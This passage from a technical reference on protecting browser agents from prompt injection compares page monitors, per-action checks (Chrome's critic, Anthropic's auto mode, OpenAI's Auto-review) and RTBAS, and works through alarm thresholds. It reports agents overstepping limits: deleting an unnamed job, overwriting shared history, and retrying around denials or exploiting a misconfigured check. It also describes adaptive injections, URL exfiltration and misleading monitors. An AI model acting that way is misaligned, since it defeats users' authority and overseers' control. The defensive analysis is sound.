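| BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' small detector | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Legitimate pages contain many instructions, such as button labels, help text and recipes, which is probably why the general-purpose models raise so many false alarms. These models all used the same prompt, and a better one might help. The small detector also had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. When it read a simplified text version of each page instead of the HTML, its false-positive rate rose to 7.4%.

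The researchers also had 15 of the models carry out tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected command, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to look for attacks. This is a good reason to run the monitor separately from the agent, even if both use the same model.

### Attacks that look like ordinary page content

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads both the page's code and a screenshot. In the paper's tests, the larger version caught 99.7% of attacks on websites it had not seen in training and every attack in four other research collections. It raised false alarms on 0.25% of 7,605 ordinary browsing steps.

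Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, then tested the same detector on pop-ups that resembled everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again. The visible text contained nothing obviously harmful, and the danger was in where the button led. The detector made almost no difference on an agent that used both screenshots and page elements, where attacks succeeded 87.0% of the time with the detector and 89.3% without it. The agent's model was small and easy to fool, so these success rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents. But the detector's failure to flag these pop-ups doesn't depend on which agent it protects.

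*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first broad comparison of injection detectors for web agents, had earlier produced similar results. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, some detectors recognised explicit instructions but largely failed when an attack contained none.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the WARD detector on their pop-ups. It then stopped all of the attacks, but its false-positive rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for an agent that used only screenshots, and to 77% for one that also used page elements. It also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from another collection, where it had previously flagged none. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Reporting only recall, as OpenAI did for its one-day update, would not show this kind of increase in false positives.

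The hidden review could pose the same problem if it presents the new address as a routine shipping correction. A monitor strict enough to flag that would probably also flag many honest shops.

### Attackers who revise their text

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker sees a failure and tries again, which a fixed collection of attacks can't show. They used 1,024 tasks and an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their automated attacker began with a command found on a real page and could make up to 64 attempts, using feedback from each failed run.

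| | No monitor | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original command succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The monitor blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original commands, but almost all of the attacks that eventually succeeded used revised pages that it let through. It raised the attacker's average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. That may be enough to deter someone who plants one review and moves on, but it offers much less protection against someone who can buy the same product and practise on it in private.

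The screenshot detector SnapGuard failed even more sharply. It held the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' original pop-ups to 16%, but the rate rose to 81% once the attacker adapted. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check of the screen's visual complexity, so it had been responding to the layout of the test pages more than to the attacks.

An attacker can also target the monitor, because a monitor built on a language model reads the hostile text too. When Cao and colleagues added text meant to mislead the monitor, the recall of an earlier detector, WebAgentGuard, fell from 85% to 23% in one test. The recall of WARD, which had been trained on similar tricks, stayed at 100%. WARD also did well against an automated attacker that revised its text, but the pop-up results show that this robustness didn't extend to a different style of attack.

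### Images and long pages

Monitors that read only text miss commands in images, and those that read only screenshots miss hidden code. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the original BrowseSafe detector, which reads text, caught 95% of attacks in one collection and none in two others. Giving a general-purpose model images instead of text doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.4 nano caught at least 90% of attacks in the HTML that Chen and colleagues tested, but only about 25% in screenshots of the same pages.

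Monitors catch more attacks when they scan a page in several formats. The open model GPT-OSS 20B found 74% of attacks in its best text format and 88% when an alarm in any of three formats counted as a detection. But this requires more scans per page and probably causes more false alarms.

Page length is also a problem. Jev 1.13, a model that only classifies text, couldn't process about 12% of the HTML pages, mostly because they were too long. Splitting a page into pieces avoids the limit but adds work, and long screenshots also have to be split into tiles.

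Small detectors make it affordable to scan every page an agent opens. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages and takes roughly a fifth of a second to scan a page's HTML or a full screenshot. The leading general-purpose models cost between $19 and $181 for the same number of pages.

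## Checks on each action before it runs

Even if a page monitor misses the hidden review, the attacker gains nothing until the agent types the new address or forwards the email. An action check examines those actions before they run.

In the common design, a separate component receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether the request authorises the action. It then allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user to decide. For example, a request to buy shoes and email the receipt doesn't authorise forwarding a private email to a stranger, regardless of what the agent read during the task.

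The component that checks each action can be ordinary code or a model, and most products combine the two. The hardest design decision is how much context to show the model, because the context that would help it judge an action often includes the attacker's text.

### Chrome's alignment critic

Parker describes Chrome's critic as a separate Gemini model that runs after the planning model chooses an action. It checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and it receives metadata about the action but no raw page content. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

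Suppose the hidden review causes the planning model to try to forward the private email. The critic might receive little more than the user's request, the site, the type of action and the recipient. That should be enough for it to reject the action, and the review's wording can't influence the critic because the critic never receives it.

Parker makes the slightly narrower claim that web content can't poison the critic *directly*. The planning model has read the review, and it chooses what to type and where to click. If the metadata includes text that the agent is about to enter, an attacker could try to get a misleading sentence to the critic through the planning model. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains.

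The changed delivery address is harder to catch. Entering an address is a normal part of buying shoes, and the user's request didn't say where to send them. The critic isn't given the page, so it may lack the information that the new address replaces a saved one. It could reasonably approve the step, and the next chance to catch the attack would then be the confirmation request.

Clicks are also harder to describe than commands. A command to delete a folder includes the folder's name, but for a click at certain coordinates, software has to work out which button is there. If that software relies on the button's label, it may be misled by a label the attacker wrote, as in the earlier example of a "Save draft" button that transferred money. Even a critic that never reads the page therefore depends on an accurate description of the action. Parker gives no error rates for Chrome's critic.

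### Limits on which sites the agent can use

The critic may make mistakes, so Chrome also limits what a misled agent can reach. This matters because in four of the seven browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested in early 2026, an injected command on one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

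Chrome's design keeps two lists of origins (roughly, individual websites) for each session:

- **Read-only origins.** The agent can read their content.
- **Read-writable origins.** The agent can also click and type there.

The planning model proposes sites, and a gating function that never reads web content decides which are relevant to the task. Chrome can then withhold content from all other sites. For example, if a shop's page contains an advert from one of those other sites, the agent doesn't receive the advert. Before the agent opens a new site, a variant of the critic checks the site's relevance, whether the agent or a page initiated the navigation.

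For the shoe errand, a running magazine could be read-only, while the shop and the webmail service would have to be read-writable. An injected command to paste the private email into a form on the attacker's site would fail, because that site is on neither list. But the limits would not stop a command to forward the email, because forwarding uses only the webmail service, which the task needs. An attacker could also tell the agent to paste the email into a public review in the shop. Site limits reduce the ways data can leak, but the critic still has to check actions on the permitted sites.

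Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. Parker doesn't say whether this version let the agent act on every site it was allowed to read or let it read sites that no list restricted. Either would be weaker than the full design. Google planned to adjust the limits after observing how they affected users' tasks, because a strict gating function would interrupt many legitimate ones.

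### Data that leaves through a web address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how opening a link can leak data. An attacker injects a command for the agent to open an address on the attacker's site with something private, such as a document's title, added to the end. The agent's browser sends the whole address to the site, and the site's server logs it, so the data leaks without anyone filling in a form or pressing "send". This can also happen in the background, when the agent loads an image or previews a link.

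OpenAI gives two reasons why letting agents open only well-known sites isn't enough to protect them. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, which could train people to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address the agent is about to open against an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something the agent has just read in the user's mailbox. If it isn't, either the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

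Chrome applies a similar rule to addresses that its model generates, allowing only known, public ones. Ordinary code does this check in Chrome, so persuasive text on a page can't change the result.

Many legitimate addresses, such as links to private documents or personal order pages, aren't public. They would fail the test, and the user would then have to judge them. An attacker could also get around the rule in principle by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent open them in an order that spells out a password, since every address would be public. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, so the check doesn't cover what an agent types into a form or writes in an email.

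### Anthropic's auto mode

The details that Anthropic has published about auto mode describe the version in Claude Code, where most risky actions are commands, so the check in its browser extension may differ. In Claude Code, an action passes through up to three stages:

1. **Allowlists.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let dangerous commands skip the check.
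2. **Edits within the project.** Claude can change files in the project folder without a check, because developers can review the edits and undo them.
3. **The classifier.** Everything else goes to a separate model, including shell commands, web requests and actions in outside services.

A browser agent has less use for the second stage, since a sent email or a placed order has no undo history.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms. Its instructions include more than 20 default rules about what to block, and users can add their own rules and exceptions. Anthropic later added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

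The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the user never identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

#### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions, including any web pages it has read.

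Removing the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved something earlier. Removing the results keeps out most injected commands. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website "for validation", the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the attempt to send passwords to an outside site, which the user didn't ask for.

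The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", it might have found that number through a proper search or made it up. Likewise, in the shoe errand, the classifier couldn't tell whether a delivery address came from the user's profile or from the hidden review.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier more or less information. When it included the agent's explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. When it left out the explanations, the results and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

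Some of the missing context can come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's check, Anthropic added a lookup of whether code is going somewhere public and information about unsaved work that a command would discard. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised check caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed. A browser could similarly tell the check whether a delivery address matches the one in the user's profile.

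#### Why it misses dangerous actions

The classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's single approval of a similar earlier action as standing permission.

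These mistakes are understandable because the danger of overwriting history is clear from the command, but whether "clean up" includes it depends on what the user meant. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A browser agent would face the same difficulty with a request to "sort out my inbox", which might or might not include deleting anything.

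#### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the decision. After a false alarm, Claude therefore usually makes one extra attempt and continues the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the check to miss a dangerous action. If a check missed one dangerous action in ten, and each attempt were independent, three attempts would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a check that blocks a command will usually block a close copy of it, but retrying would help an agent more if it tried different methods.

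### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can use, but it must request approval to go outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests in the user's place.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

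OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The extra information should help it trace a delivery address to its source, but may also include the attacker's text.

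So far the evidence on that trade-off is mixed. On OpenAI's synthetic injection tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code or send data out. When the tests also included deleting and altering data, the figure fell to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the actions it allowed weren't serious. It denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent exceeded its instructions. But people and automated attackers searching for weaknesses found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

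| | Chrome's critic | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Every proposed action | Actions that no allowlist or project rule covers | Actions that need approval to leave the sandbox |
| Reads web pages or other results | No | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Reads the agent's explanations | Not specified | No | Visible updates only |
| After repeated blocks | Can return control to the user | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

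A user who disagrees with Auto-review's denial of an action can approve that action for one retry. The reviewer checks the action again, taking the approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

For browsing, the main limitation of Auto-review is that it may not cover actions within a site. Opening a new website triggers a review, but the documentation lists none for ordinary clicks on a site the agent can already use. On the shoe errand, Auto-review would check whether the agent should open the shop and the mailbox. It might not check whether the agent should forward the private email, because the agent would already have access to the mailbox. The user would then depend on the agent following its confirmation policy.

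#### How much Auto-review helped

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that on an internal test of computer use, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 22.0% of tasks without Auto-review and 4.3% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. Over 1,000 such tasks, this would mean about 177 fewer unintended outcomes with Sol and six fewer with Astra.

OpenAI chose the tasks because they tended to cause misbehaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The announcement gives no sample sizes, so it's hard to tell whether Astra's small improvement was more than chance. It also doesn't report how many legitimate actions the reviewer blocked, or make clear whether the confirmation policy was active in the runs with Auto-review. Still, Astra did better without the reviewer than Sol did with it, so the choice of model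 seems to matter at least as much as the check for unintended outcomes of this kind.

A check also has to work when an agent tries to get around a denial. OpenAI tested this in simulated office tasks that began just after Auto-review had denied an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs. It mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. Astra made no such attempts.

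Astra was less obedient in OpenAI's earlier test, which used ordinary errors and warnings. One likely reason is that an Auto-review denial includes an explicit instruction not to pursue a similar action, while the agent has to infer the restriction's purpose from an "access denied" message. If so, developers should explain a block to the agent as well as making the action fail.

### The dispute over replacing the person

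Wang and colleagues argue that no automated check can replace the user, because only the user can settle what they intended. Part of their argument is that people's requests can be incomplete or too broad. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files an agent may change, and a request to follow the instructions in a document may accidentally authorise whatever an attacker put there. A better model would interpret such requests more skilfully, but it would still lack any information the user never expressed.

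They also consider it circular to use one language model to guard another, since an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. They would rather have users state their wishes directly. A rule such as "only read files in this folder" needs no interpretation, and software can enforce it exactly.

Anthropic bases its argument on how people respond when asked to approve actions, citing its users' high approval rate and its study of paid testers. If most users approve by habit, replacing their answers with a competent check should make them safer, even if the check sometimes misunderstands what they want.

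Both arguments have merit, and they concern different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's own analysis supports Wang and colleagues on intent, because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading what the user had agreed to. But users' knowledge of what they want doesn't help if they don't read the approval request. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They call current approval systems broken and suggest that models could filter out the clear cases.

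The circular problem is less severe than they suggest when the judge can't read the attacker's text, as in Chrome and auto mode. They recognise that restricting a judge's inputs can help, but think such a judge would suit only narrow, structured decisions. Deciding whether a shoe errand includes forwarding an email seems narrow enough, but deciding whether "sort out my inbox" includes deleting old receipts does not.

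#### Whether products already check intent

Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice as evidence. In a survey of 21 production systems as of April 2026, they found none that checked an agent's later actions against the user's original request, a technique called "intent anchoring". They take this as a sign that companies have learned from experience to rely on people.

The survey's count of zero seems too low. The survey included Claude Code, and Anthropic had described its auto mode in March. Auto mode's classifier compares actions with the user's messages, which is very close to the survey's definition. Harmless actions skip the classifier, but that exception seems too small to justify a count of zero.

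Chrome is another counterexample, although Wang and colleagues don't name it among their examples. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the "auto browse" feature on January 28. Google Cloud describes the alignment critic as part of that feature.

More products have added automated checks. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April, around the survey's cutoff. The coding tool Cursor, also in the survey, now has a feature of the same name. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify it with the familiar concern that people stop reading requests carefully after seeing too many. If companies' choices are good evidence about which approach works, they now at least partly support automated checks.

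This weakens the argument from industry practice but not the one about missing information. None of these systems has removed the user entirely.

In one of Wang and colleagues' proposals, the agent would look for ambiguities in the request before starting and ask about them while the user is still thinking about the task. For the shoe errand, it might ask, "Should I use your saved delivery address?" An action check could then compare the order with a clear answer. They haven't tested the idea, and it wouldn't help with choices that nobody can foresee at the start.

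### RTBAS: asking only about uncertain cases

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that combines automated checks with a limited role for the user. The system tracks where information came from, which auto mode's classifier often can't do. Wang and colleagues cite it as a promising way to reduce the number of requests, but say that no production system has adopted it.

RTBAS adapts information-flow control, an established security method that labels data and restricts where it can go. It works as follows:

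1. **Label the information.** Each piece of text is marked as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. A hotel review would be untrusted, and a card number would be private.
2. **Find what matters.** Before the agent's next step, a screener estimates which pieces of text are relevant. The screener can be a second language model or a small network that measures how strongly the agent's output depends on each piece.
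3. **Hide the rest.** The system removes any other text whose labels are more restrictive than those of the relevant pieces. If the next step needs only trusted text, the agent chooses it without seeing any untrusted text.
4. **Compare the labels with the action.** The action inherits the labels of the information behind it. If the rules for that action permit those labels, it runs. Otherwise, the system asks the user.

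If the screener wrongly ignores an untrusted review, the system hides that review from the agent, so it can't influence the agent. A screening mistake can therefore cause a needless request or a failed task, but it shouldn't let an attack through.

On the shoe errand, RTBAS could treat an address from the user's profile as trusted and let the agent use it without asking. An address from the hidden review would be untrusted, so RTBAS would ask the user first. It would also have to ask about some legitimate actions. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to find a recipe for lamingtons (Australian sponge cakes) and buy the special ingredients. The agent has to choose what to buy based on an untrusted website, so only the user can judge whether the purchase is acceptable.

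Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with 629 attack cases. The test had no users, so RTBAS skipped any action that would have needed their confirmation. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules, and the agent completed almost as many tasks under attack as it did without RTBAS. RTBAS did not track one possible injected command because it was in text the user had written, which the researchers had labelled as trusted.

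In a smaller test of 37 tasks involving private data, a system that asked for confirmation whenever private data was present did so needlessly in 11. The better version of RTBAS asked needlessly in three, but it failed to ask in four where it should have. It also roughly doubled the time and cost of running an agent on the banking tasks.

This design would be difficult to apply to web browsing. Someone has to label the text, and it is often unclear which parts of a page an outsider could have written. Many browsing tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. AgentDojo's messaging tasks often required this too, and with RTBAS the agent completed only 22% to 33% of them when there was no attack. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without confirmation. A browser agent that followed their rule strictly might have to ask the user about a large share of its work.

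## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding when to interrupt

RTBAS asks the user whenever its labels leave doubt. Most other monitors and checks produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. Suppose a page monitor gives a blatant injected command 0.9, an attack disguised as a "routine shipping correction" 0.5, and an honest review that tells readers to ignore the size chart 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 catches only the blatant command, while 0.4 catches both attacks but also flags the honest review.

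OpenAI tuned Operator's monitor for high recall but accepted slightly lower recall for its automated code reviewer, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. A plausible reason is that tests or a colleague may still catch a bug the reviewer misses, while a user can't take back an email the agent has forwarded.

### Why most alarms can be false

The calculations in this section are this reference's own, worked from published figures, except where the text credits someone else.

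Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. If alarms are independent, a task of 50 harmless screens has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − (1 − 0.00336)^50).

The share of alarms that are genuine depends mostly on how rare attacks are. With the monitor's 99% recall, a million screens would produce these results:

| Hostile screens | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
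|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 3,323 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 3,353 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,356 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,357 | 0.3% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. When one screen in 10,000 is hostile, 97% of alarms are false, so users are likely to learn to ignore them.

Shire and Kim (2026) found the same effect in *PIDS-Bench* with a detector that did very well on a standard test. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of its alarms were correct, but only 7% were correct when one in 1,000 was an attack.

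### When false alarms cluster

The 15% figure assumes that false alarms on different screens are independent, but the same harmless text often stays in view while an agent scrolls or types. The meme caption that set off Operator's monitor could easily have done so again on the next screen. If false alarms came in runs of four screens, the same 0.34% rate per screen would affect only about 4% of 50-screen tasks, with about four false alarms in each.

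*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence that false alarms cluster in the same tasks. It tested 15 injection detectors on the results that an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and transaction records. One detector, Meta's Prompt Guard 1, flagged 31.9% of the harmless results in AgentDojo. With an average of 3.5 results per task, about 74% of tasks would have had at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. The actual share was 53.6%. Differences in task length probably explain some of the gap, but clustering also seems to contribute.

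False alarms can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless, security-related prompts taken from public collections. Someone researching phishing might therefore get an alarm on page after page while someone buying shoes gets none, and an average rate would describe neither experience. A monitor could reduce the repetition by recording which passages the user has marked as safe, as long as it checks them again if the text changes.

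### Choosing a threshold in advance

One common method is to set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. *SearchInject* (2026), which describes a filter for pages that a search system passes to a language model, set the limit at 0.5% of harmless results. The best threshold within that limit was 0.974, which caught 80.4% of the attack pages used for tuning. The paper notes that this threshold isn't guaranteed to keep false alarms within 0.5% on new pages.

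The harmless examples used to set a detector's threshold need to resemble what the agent will read. In Liu's tests, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score. When Liu raised PIGuard's threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless results, the detector caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injected commands. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 95.1% in BIPIA, a collection that shared training material with the detector.

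Some detectors don't have this flaw. At the 1% rate, the best one caught 82.2% of the injected commands in AgentDojo and all of them in a second set of agent tasks. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results and counting how many tasks they would stop. The tests used simulated services with tidy records, so rates on real web pages would differ.

Long pages need a stricter threshold if the monitor scans them in pieces and raises an alarm when any piece looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document divided into 402 windows. If each window independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole document is 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%. To keep the document's rate at 1%, each window's rate would have to be about one in 40,000. The document's real rate should be lower than 98% because overlapping windows share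 text and their false alarms would cluster, but a single threshold will still flag long pages more often than short ones.

Changing the threshold cannot fix some errors. Shire and Kim found that their detector gave 32% of its hardest harmless examples a score of at least 0.9, as high as the scores of many real attacks. They tried every threshold on three detectors, but none lowered the false-positive rate on the security-related prompts to 10% without an unacceptable loss of overall accuracy. Adding more harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but it barely changed the best detector's false-alarm rate on the prompts from public collections.

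### Filtering in two stages

A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms without slowing down every action. Auto mode's classifier works this way, with a fast first stage that leans toward blocking. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
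| Data theft missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions. It can't catch harmful actions that the first stage let through, and it adds misses whenever it clears a harmful action that the first stage flagged. It cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received, but also about 11% of the overreaching ones and 4% of the data thefts.

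Whether that is a good exchange depends on how rare overreaching actions are. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrongful blocks per 100,000 actions and let through about 10 more overreaching actions. The exchange is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than roughly 780 wrongful blocks, which seems true of deleting a scratch file but not of deleting a customer database.

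The 17% is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. After later hardening with Apollo Research, misses on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A count of blocked actions is weak evidence of accuracy on its own. Anthropic reports that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4% would also block at least one action in about 10% of sessions if every session consisted of 26 harmless actions.

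#### Harder requests produce more errors of both kinds

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asked Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode's classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. When file edits that skip the classifier are included, auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions.

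Ji and colleagues say that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Still, people do make vague requests. The classifier had many misses and many false alarms, which together suggest that it couldn't tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Moving the threshold wouldn't help with that.

In the same test, auto mode became stricter when a request concerned a shared or live system instead of a low-impact one, much like a change of threshold. It missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions, down from 88.1%, but blocked 34.8% of authorised ones, up from 9.2%. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

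Better information can reduce both harm and wrongful blocks. In Wu and colleagues' study of hidden destructive code, giving the approver the whole conversation instead of the command alone reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but increased wrongful blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%, much as a stricter threshold would. Only observing the command's effects reduced both. A browser agent may therefore benefit more from checking whether a delivery address is in the user's profile than from adjusting the score at which a strange address triggers an alarm.

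### What a false alarm costs

Four wrongful blocks per 1,000 actions may be a nuisance or a serious problem, depending on what happens after each one.

If a block ends the task, a task with 50 checked actions has about an 18% chance of being ended by a false alarm. Dropping flagged material can also keep a task from being completed, because the agent may need that material. Liu counts a task as stopped if a detector flags any of the task's harmless results, and by that measure ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks.

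If the agent asks the user instead, the task can continue after a short interruption, or it may sit idle until the user comes back. Needless requests also make users more likely to dismiss later ones.

The least disruptive response to an alarm is to let the agent try another route, as in auto mode, where a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. A browser agent may have fewer alternatives than an agent writing a file, because usually only one button places the order.

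The right threshold depends on what the monitor does when it flags a page. A monitor that only adds a warning to the agent's context can reasonably flag many more pages than one that pauses the session. A developer could also set several thresholds on the same score, so that the monitor warns the agent about a mildly suspicious page, asks the user about a more suspicious one, and blocks a page only when it is almost certainly an attack.

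### A rule for asking the user

The decision to interrupt depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the step is harmful.
- **L** is the loss if a harmful step goes ahead.
- **h** is the chance that the person refuses a harmful step when asked.
- **c** is the cost of interrupting.

Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user bears the cost c and still suffers the loss whenever they approve a harmful step, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − h) × L. Asking is better when it costs less than going ahead, which simplifies to:

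**p × L × h > c**

Zhou and colleagues credit Horvitz with early models that used expected benefits and drawbacks to determine when software should intervene.

Suppose an interruption costs the user $0.50 in time and annoyance. The table shows how likely harm must be for a confirmation request to be worthwhile, first for a careful reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful steps and then for one who refuses 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers.

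| Possible loss | Threshold for p at h = 0.9 | Threshold for p at h = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.8% | 18% |
| $200 | 0.28% | 1.8% |
| $5,000 | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Under this rule, an alarm can be worth raising even if it is usually false. If one screen in 10,000 were hostile, about 3% of Operator's alarms would be genuine. With $200 at stake and a careful reviewer, pausing would be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise obey at least one in ten of the injected commands behind the genuine alarms. With the less careful reviewer, the agent would have to obey nearly two-thirds of them.

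#### What the simple rule leaves out

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers refused 8% to 14% of harmless requests, depending on the display. If 10% of harmless requests end in a refusal and each refusal costs the user $5 of lost work, that adds about $0.50 to c and doubles the thresholds in the table.

The rule also compares asking only with going ahead. When h is low, it recommends fewer requests, but this doesn't make the unasked steps safe. Take a step with a 5% chance of causing a $200 loss, and suppose that blocking it would cost the user $5 if it was harmless:

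| Response | Expected cost at h = 0.9 | Expected cost at h = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Ask | $1.50 | $9.14 |
| Block | $4.75 | $4.75 |

Asking the user to confirm an action is the best choice if they review it carefully. If they don't, asking is barely better than letting the agent proceed, and blocking the action leads to about half the loss. Handing control to the user may work better than asking or blocking, since the user has to carry out the step and can't just click "yes".

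The hardest quantity to estimate is p. An agent misled by a hostile page will estimate it to be near zero, so the estimate should come from a component that hasn't read the page, or from a fixed rule about the type of action.

Finally, some permissions shouldn't depend on a calculation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a more detailed formula that weighs the benefits of acting against interruption, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. It adds that a lack of authorisation can't be treated only as a penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. An agent that finds a very good price on shoes still doesn't have permission to open a store credit account. The rule is better suited to deciding which optional requests to add to those the confirmation policy requires.

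### How frequent requests weaken one another

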